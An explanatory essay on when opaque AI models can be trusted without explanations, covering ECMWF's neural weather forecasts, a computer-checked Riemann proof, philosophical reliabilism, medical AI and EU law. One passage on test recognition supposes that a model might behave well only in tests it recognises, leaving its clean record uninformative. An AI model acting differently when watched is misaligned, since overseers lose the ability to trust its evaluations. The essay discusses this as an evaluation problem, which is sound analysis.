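Weather forecasters learn whether they were right within days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two forecasting systems side by side. The older IFS calculates the weather from physical equations, while the newer AIFS is a neural network trained mainly on a reconstruction of the weather since 1979. The AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses each prediction as input for the next, up to 15 days out. It depends on physics indirectly, because the IFS supplies its starting conditions and a physical model helped produce the reconstruction.

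ECMWF has used the AIFS routinely since February 2025, and since July 2025 has also run a version that produces many slightly different forecasts to show the range of likely outcomes. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that both versions are more accurate than their physical counterparts on most measures, and that their errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller. For rain, the improvement is about 10%, so a forecast is as good as a physical one made half a day to a day later. The AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, but it makes the storms too weak, so its intensity errors are generally larger.

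ECMWF has an unusually good track record to study because it makes global forecasts four times a day and can compare each with the actual weather and with a rival forecast for the same day. There are far fewer independent cases than forecasts, though, because one misjudged storm makes the forecast wrong for thousands of places at once.

The AIFS had good average scores, but in 2025 it began to predict rain day after day at certain fixed points, including one in the Fens in England and another in southern Mongolia, even under cloudless high pressure. It usually predicted a millimetre or two a day, but sometimes 25. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* traces the fault to a link between soil moisture and rain that the network had learned and that makes no physical sense. The network had partly learned to predict rain from wet soil, although it is rain that makes soil wet. According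 to ECMWF's Ewan Pinnington, in slides titled *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (2026), the fault appeared when an update to the IFS changed the soil moisture values that the network starts from.

People could recognise this fault from the output because they know that rain does not fall from a clear sky. Finding the reason made the repair possible. ECMWF reduced the weight on soil moisture in the training error by a factor of 100 and retrained the network, and the false rain disappeared. The new network's overall skill was about the same, so the average scores had hardly reflected the problem.

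ECMWF now takes more care when the network's inputs change. Its *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026) explains that the old network did worse when it started from data produced by a new version of the IFS, so ECMWF replaced both systems on the same day in May 2026.

### Weather without precedent

A good record on ordinary days may be weak evidence of how a system will perform on extreme ones. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's physical model with three neural networks from other organisations: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The comparison used weather from 2020, which was not in the networks' training data. Over all days, most of the networks predicted temperature better than the physical model, and all three predicted wind better.

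The next test covered only values that broke the local record for that month in the data from 1979 to 2017. These included about 163,000 heat records, counted separately for each grid point, and tens of thousands of records for cold and wind. The physical model did better than the networks at almost all forecast lengths. The networks tended to predict hot records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

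Picking events because they turned out extreme could favour a model that predicts extremes too often, so the researchers also selected cases in which the forecast exceeded the record. They got the same result. They did not test the AIFS. Networks do not fail on every unprecedented event, and GraphCast predicted the extraordinary rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions.

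The equations in a physical weather model hold on the hottest day ever measured as well as on an average one. This known mechanism gives forecasters a reason to trust the model beyond past conditions, which a track record alone cannot do. It isn't a guarantee, since the physical model also underestimated heat and wind records somewhat.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A track record is unnecessary when someone can check the answer itself. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the release consisted of a four-page note and the proof itself, with no paper. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every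 step.

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people processed all 17 million lines without errors and got the same exported proof.
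3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. **Every step is valid.** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

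The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results the proof depends on.

Accepting a proof that passes these checks doesn't require trusting Claude. If a model failed 999 times before producing a proof that passed, that proof would be just as good as one from a model that had never failed. Readers still have to trust the formal statement and the checking programs, which is why the communities examined both so closely.

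### Reasons for a theorem and reasons for finding it

The Lean files contain a complete set of reasons why the Riemann hypothesis is true. They are hard for people to use because they have so many steps, but each step states a definite mathematical claim, unlike a single weight in a network.

Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and unfinished. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it fully proves, and relies on the Lean files for the rest. Mathematicians therefore knew that the theorem was true before they had a full explanation that a person could follow.

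The Lean files do not record the features and computation that led Claude to try one construction and not another. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Its justification of the result is much shorter, but they wrote it after the discovery, so it can't be a record of how Claude found the proof. In a simpler case, Claude's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59 also did not describe the computation it had used.

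### Which tasks allow such checks

This kind of checking is possible when people can state exactly what makes an answer right and a program can test for it. For example, a program can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and a school timetable by testing it against each rule, such as the rule that no teacher can be in two rooms at once.

Sometimes only part of a claim is easy to check. If a model claims to have found the shortest delivery route, a program can quickly confirm that the route visits every customer and is 80 kilometres long, but showing that no shorter route exists may be very hard. The model could also supply a proof that none exists, and the program would then need to check only that proof.

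Computer code falls in between. Running a program on 3,000 random inputs without an error is evidence, like any other track record, that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for inputs of that kind. A formal proof that the program meets its specification covers every input, but for many programs the difficult part is writing a specification that captures what users want.

No program can check a mammogram score, a sepsis alert or a ten-day forecast in this way, because whether it is right depends on a patient's body or next week's weather. Likewise, the output "male" for a photograph of a retina can be checked only by looking up the patient's sex, which shows whether the network was right about that photograph but not about any other.

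## Whether trust requires an explanation

A model is useful because people can accept some of its answers without checking them. Someone who looked up every patient's sex, for example, would have no use for the retinal network. Philosophers disagree about whether people may accept unchecked answers when nobody knows the model's reasons.

### The case for doing without

The most detailed defence is computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it in *Grounds for trust* for computer simulations, which take far too many steps for a person to follow. They hold that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine raises the chance that the next cup will be good too, while one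 from an unreliable machine is just luck.

They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Developers check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements.
- Researchers check whether quite different models of the same thing give the same result.
- Programmers know which methods have worked in the past and which have failed.
- Experts judge the program and its results. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

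In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) extend the view to medicine. They argue that if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that its doses are right, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In 2019, the philosopher Alex London compared opaque models with medicines. According to Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, London argues that medicine often has treatments that work before anyone can correctly explain why, so doctors should judge models as they judge treatments, preferably by randomised trials. In 2020, Maya Krishnan argued that people who ask for explanations usually want something else, which they can get in other ways. According to Buijsman, one of her examples is discrimination, which people can detect by comparing a model's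 outputs for different groups.

Combined, these arguments amount to something like this:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. People can establish that a model is reliable without knowing its reasons.
3. The model stays reliable in the cases where people use it.
4. A more reliable model leads to better decisions.
5. Decision-makers owe the people affected good decisions, but not the model's reasons.
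6. So people may act on the model's answers without an explanation.

This is a reconstruction, and not all of these writers accept every step. Durán and Jongsma, for instance, deny that justified belief in a model's answer is enough to justify acting on it.

Even the first premise needs some care. Goldman's original theory does not require people to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to check a simulation. Those reasons may depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer where the chain ends. In practice, the dispute is therefore mostly about the second premise.

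### How to tell that a model is reliable

A high score on held-out data is not enough to justify trusting a network. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) gives the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on about 1,850 identity photographs. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting.

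Durán still calls the network unreliable. He divides the evidence for reliability into three types: technical performance, a connection to established science, and acceptance by scientists and others after debate, testing and replication. The face network has only the first type. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects it to the distance between a person's eyes. The random labels don't rule out a shortcut either. If the two groups' photographs came from different sources, a network could have learned to recognise the source, as the COVID-19 networks did with chest X-rays.

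Durán's standard is sensible here, but it is awkward for the retinal network, which also had no connection to established science yet was accurate on new patients. A reliabilist could reply that strong evidence of one type can make up for weak evidence of another, and Durán says that no single indicator is decisive. But he doesn't say how to weigh the indicators, and Grote objects that computational reliabilism is too vague for a hospital to use in deciding how accurate or robust a model must be.

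Knowing a model's reasons can also help people judge its reliability, as it did when researchers found that the pneumonia network relied on the metal token. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one indicator of reliability among others. At one point they call it necessary, which seems to conflict with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

Reliabilists' main argument against relying on transparency is that it leads to a regress. If a second program produces a heatmap to explain the first, the user has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. But reliabilists can't easily make this argument, because by their own theory an opaque explanation method is trustworthy if it has a good record. Most heatmaps have a poor record in tests where the reasons were planted, which is a better reason to distrust them than their opacity.

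### How far models resemble medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. A wrong explanation can do harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

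These cases show that medicine does not generally require an explanation before treatment, but not that a trial of a model is as informative as a trial of a drug. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) quotes a reply by Carissa Véliz and colleagues that aspirin works the same way year after year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information.

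Grote adds that drug trial results often carry over to ordinary practice if the trial included all the relevant kinds of patient, but that a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. Google's system for detecting eye damage from diabetes is an example. According to Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, it was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs. In a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting, and it became a burden to the nurses.

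A reliabilist can answer that testing revealed this problem too, and that knowing how something works does not prevent it. Theunissen and Browning's example of the pulse oximeter supports this reply. The device shines light through a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from the light that comes out the other side. The principle is well understood, but the device often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin because its makers had tested it mostly on white people.

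The comparison with medicines supports London's demand for trials, but it also implies that models need trials in more places and more often.

Pierce and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that accuracy is enough to justify a treatment for today's patient, but that explanations matter for future patients because medicine improves by understanding causes. They also insist that doctors know what a model's output means. A review of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, found 44 different definitions of the condition. A doctor who sees a warning from one of these models may not know which definition it uses, however accurate the model is. Epic's sepsis model had a similar problem because its developer had defined sepsis by billing codes.

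### When the model or its surroundings change

A model's performance can decline even if no one changes the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several ways this can happen in a hospital. New software may record the same information in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different patterns of disease. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to ask to be tested for it.

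The usual remedy is to update the model, but an updated model can be better on average and still make mistakes that its users have learned not to expect. Suppose the old version was right in 90 of 100 cases and the new one is right in 93. The new version may have corrected nine of the ten old mistakes but made six new ones. Researchers call the share of previously correct answers that remain correct the compatibility score, which here is 84 out of 90, or 93%. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old version would wrongly trust the new one in those six cases. Hatherley reports that people and models working together have performed worse after updates, until the users adjusted.

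Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot tell why a new version of a model gives a different answer from the old one for the same input. An ordinary post-hoc explanation does not help, because it describes only the current version.

Reliabilists can accept all of this. Durán writes that a model may be reliable only locally, and that continued failures make it unreliable. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. Reliabilists reply that each version should be tested in each place where it is used.

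Testing each version separately can leave too few cases to show that failures are rare. A hospital that can check 3,000 cases a year but receives a new version every month can check only 250 cases per version. If it finds no errors in those 250, the results support a failure rate below about 1.2%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 cases without errors. To count the earlier cases too, the hospital would need a reason to believe that the update had not changed anything relevant. An explanation of what changed could provide that reason, even if it left most of the model unexplained.

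Reliability also depends on which cases one counts. A model may be better than a doctor for patients in general but worse for those with a particular disease. Hatherley argues that reliabilism therefore can't settle many disagreements between doctors and models, since there may be no obvious reason to prefer one group of patients over another. The narrowest group that includes the patient seems the most relevant, but it has the fewest cases.

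If a model recognises tests, its results may not show how it behaves in use. Anthropic's measurements suggest that models recognise some tests fairly often. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises a quarter of them, and would behave well in those however it behaves in use. Only the other 2,250 tests then count as evidence, so the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 750. That loss is modest if the recognised tests are a random selection, but tests that offer an obvious opportunity to do harm may be especially easy to recognise. If the model recognises all such tests, its clean record is no evidence about what it would do with a real opportunity.

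A reliabilist can propose making tests more realistic and collecting records from actual use. Both help, but severe failures may be too rare to count, or too harmful to wait for. Someone who wants to rely on the tests therefore needs to know whether the model recognised them as tests. If the model doesn't mention this, it is a fact about the model's internal workings, so interpreting the record may require some knowledge of the model's reasons. The retinal network doesn't raise this problem in the same way, because it only outputs scores and could treat test photographs differently only if they looked different.

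### From a justified belief to a good decision

Durán and Jongsma use an example to explain why a reliable answer doesn't settle what to do. A model finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can believe the model and still disagree about how to weigh the risk of infection against the risk of side effects. Knowing which features raised the model's risk estimate would not resolve that disagreement.

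Buijsman challenges the argument for unexplained models even while granting, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. People usually make the final decision, and because they often rely on models inappropriately, an accurate model can still lead to bad decisions. He does not claim that a justified belief requires an explanation.

It is less clear that explanations would fix this, since they have brought little benefit in most experiments. Buijsman replies that people in these experiments did not come to understand the model, since they were no better at predicting its outputs, and so the experiments show little about what real understanding would do. He may be right, but then there is also little evidence that real understanding would help. His best positive evidence includes the maze experiment, in which the explanations helped people check answers but revealed nothing about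 a model's reasons.

He has a better argument about correcting mistakes over time. In 2021, Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. The reason for that mistake is easy to guess, but most mistakes are subtler. An engineer who knows the reason for a mistake can look for a targeted repair, as ECMWF did when it fixed the false rain in its forecasts.

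The reliabilist can reply by replacing the fourth premise. On the new premise, what matters is whether decisions made with the model's help are better than decisions made without it, rather than whether the model is accurate. Researchers can measure this directly, as they did for the whole procedure in the Swedish breast screening trial. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, there is no argument from outcomes against it. But he expects this to be rare when the person's role is to accept or reject the model's answer.

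### What decision-makers owe the people affected

Buijsman reviews several other arguments that would apply even if the outcomes were perfect. In 2022, Kate Vredenburgh based a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests. People need to know how a system of rules works so that they can plan, and what happened to them so that they can challenge mistakes or unfairness. In 2024, Seth Lazar argued from democratic legitimacy that organisations using AI to make decisions have power over people, and that this power must meet standards of procedure and authority. A benefits office that always made the right decision but never explained its decisions would still fail to meet those standards.

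Theunissen and Browning describe a patient who had gone through gruelling chemotherapy before doctors removed the cancer. A model predicted that another round of chemotherapy would make the cancer much less likely to return. The doctors pushed for the treatment but couldn't tell the patient how the model had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when it had last been evaluated. The patient was also weighing how miserable another round would be.

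Durán and Jongsma would blame the doctors' behaviour here rather than the model's opacity. In their view, patients lose their autonomy when they have no choice, and a doctor can discuss risks, side effects and alternatives without explaining the algorithm. This seems right about most of what the patient lacked. The doctors could have obtained the missing facts about the model's record and training without knowing the reasons for its outputs.

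Contesting a decision is harder without reasons, but how much harder depends on the objection. Take a person whose loan application a bank has refused:

- To object that the bank had the wrong income on file, the applicant needs to see the data that the model used.
- To find out whether a correction would have changed the result, someone has to run the model again with the corrected data.
- To object that the model gave too much weight to something irrelevant, the applicant needs to know the model's actual reasons.

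Only the last objection requires a faithful explanation. Publishing a model's purpose, error rates and known biases is no substitute because, as Buijsman points out, this information helps people challenge the system as a whole but not a decision about a particular person.

London replies that people also explain their own decisions badly, so it is unfair to ask more of a model. Buijsman answers that other people can at least examine a bad explanation and reject it. They can, but the reason they reject may be one that the decision-maker made up afterwards.

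Lazar's argument doesn't depend on how well anyone explains, and evidence that a model is accurate can't rebut it. But it applies only when an organisation uses a model to decide what someone may have or do. It doesn't apply to a weather forecast or to a network that labels retinal images in a research study, because neither has power over anyone.

### Models that people can read

One way to avoid the choice is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019, for two main reasons reported by Grote. First, she argues that post-hoc explanations often misrepresent how a model works, so adding one to an opaque model does not make it safe for important decisions. Second, she denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate, so choosing a readable model need not reduce accuracy. Readable models meet some constraint, such as using only a few features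 or ensuring that the output never falls when a certain feature rises.

In 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine. According to Grote, they advised health professionals to be wary of post-hoc explanations and to focus on whether a model is safe and effective. Hatherley cites their point that such an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning. It may therefore be a rationalisation that makes people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

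In a later paper, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from a reason that would justify the action. They argue that post-hoc methods are presented as giving the first kind but give at most the second. For example, a bank's explanation might cite an applicant's debts, which would be a good reason for refusing a loan, when the model had actually responded to the postcode. Babic and Cohen (2024) doubt that the law should require explanations that often cannot guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements of blame.

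Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends explanations that people can understand, even if they are incomplete and not fully realistic. This view has some merit, since people often give and accept incomplete explanations. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "The application would have succeeded with 5,000 euros less debt" describes only a tiny part of a model, but the bank can check whether it is true.

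The same point weakens an argument in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026). They reason that a simple second model cannot completely match an opaque model, because if it did, the opaque model would not be opaque. They conclude that the simple model's explanations are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is a problem for anyone who presents the simple model as a full replacement, but not for someone who makes a limited claim and tests it. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts check a system's outputs and certify its performance.

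Savulescu and colleagues note that readable models are hard to build for text and images. For such tasks, Grote favours a compromise that combines a deep network with readable parts. His example is a network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists compare a new image with earlier cases.

Reading a model also doesn't show why its features predict the outcome. Theunissen and Browning discuss a well-known network that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals gave patients with asthma faster and more intensive care, but using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. Theunissen and Browning doubt that a readable model would have helped, since it would have shown asthma as the most important feature without showing the role of the care. This seems too pessimistic. A doctor who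 sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk has a good reason to ask why, and is likely to know how the hospital treats such patients.

### Explaining the decision or the institution

Buijsman's own proposal is to explain the decision instead of the model. He recommends giving an opaque model a role in which a person can still justify the final decision without mentioning it. He gives three examples:

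- A system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results.
- A health insurer's model approves straightforward claims automatically. An employee assesses every other claim without seeing any recommendation, so a person can explain each refusal.
- In a Swedish study of breast screening, a radiologist and a program read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, the woman has further tests, which decide the diagnosis.

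This appeals to the insurer, since people rarely contest an approval. But the model still affects people in ways nobody can explain. Some customers wait longer because the model did not approve their claims. A woman whom only the program flagged has to come back for tests, and no radiologist can tell her what looked suspicious. A doctor may never order a test that the sepsis system failed to suggest. These burdens are smaller than an unexplained refusal or diagnosis, so the proposal reduces the problem but does not remove it.

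Theunissen and Browning would explain why the institution may rely on the system. Their institutional explanation covers the designers' goals, the assumptions and values they built in, how medical staff took part, where the system has been tested and when its next audit is due. They argue that without this background, accuracy scores and heatmaps mean little to a doctor. Similarly, a consent form before surgery works because the patient already trusts medical training, licensing and oversight.

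Such an account needs to be renewed regularly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic model to predict which patients would get worse, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, because the alternatives were also poor. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and doctors knew much more, so using the model without testing it was no longer acceptable.

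An institutional explanation is close to what reliabilists want, since most of it is evidence of reliability. It would have answered most of the chemotherapy patient's questions, but a loan applicant would not learn from it why the bank refused that particular loan.

### What European law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made about them. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

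The explanation Article 86 requires is closer to an explanation of the decision than of the model, because the article does not mention the features and computation behind the output. The article also leaves out much of medicine. It covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but a program that reads mammograms is typically high-risk because it is a medical device, so Article 86 would not give the patient a right to an explanation.

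Annex IV lists what the provider of a high-risk system must document, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and assumptions, the data, the test results and the arrangements for human oversight. Most of this would belong in an institutional explanation, but the documentation is for the authorities rather than the people affected.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It is less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86, which is in a separate chapter but depends on the Act's definition of high-risk systems.

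Data protection law already goes further for fully automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

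The word "actually" seems to rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out by running the model again on changed data, even if nobody knows how the model works. It must choose the changes carefully, because under an OR rule, where either of two problems is enough to produce the result, correcting one at a time could wrongly suggest to the customer that neither mattered.
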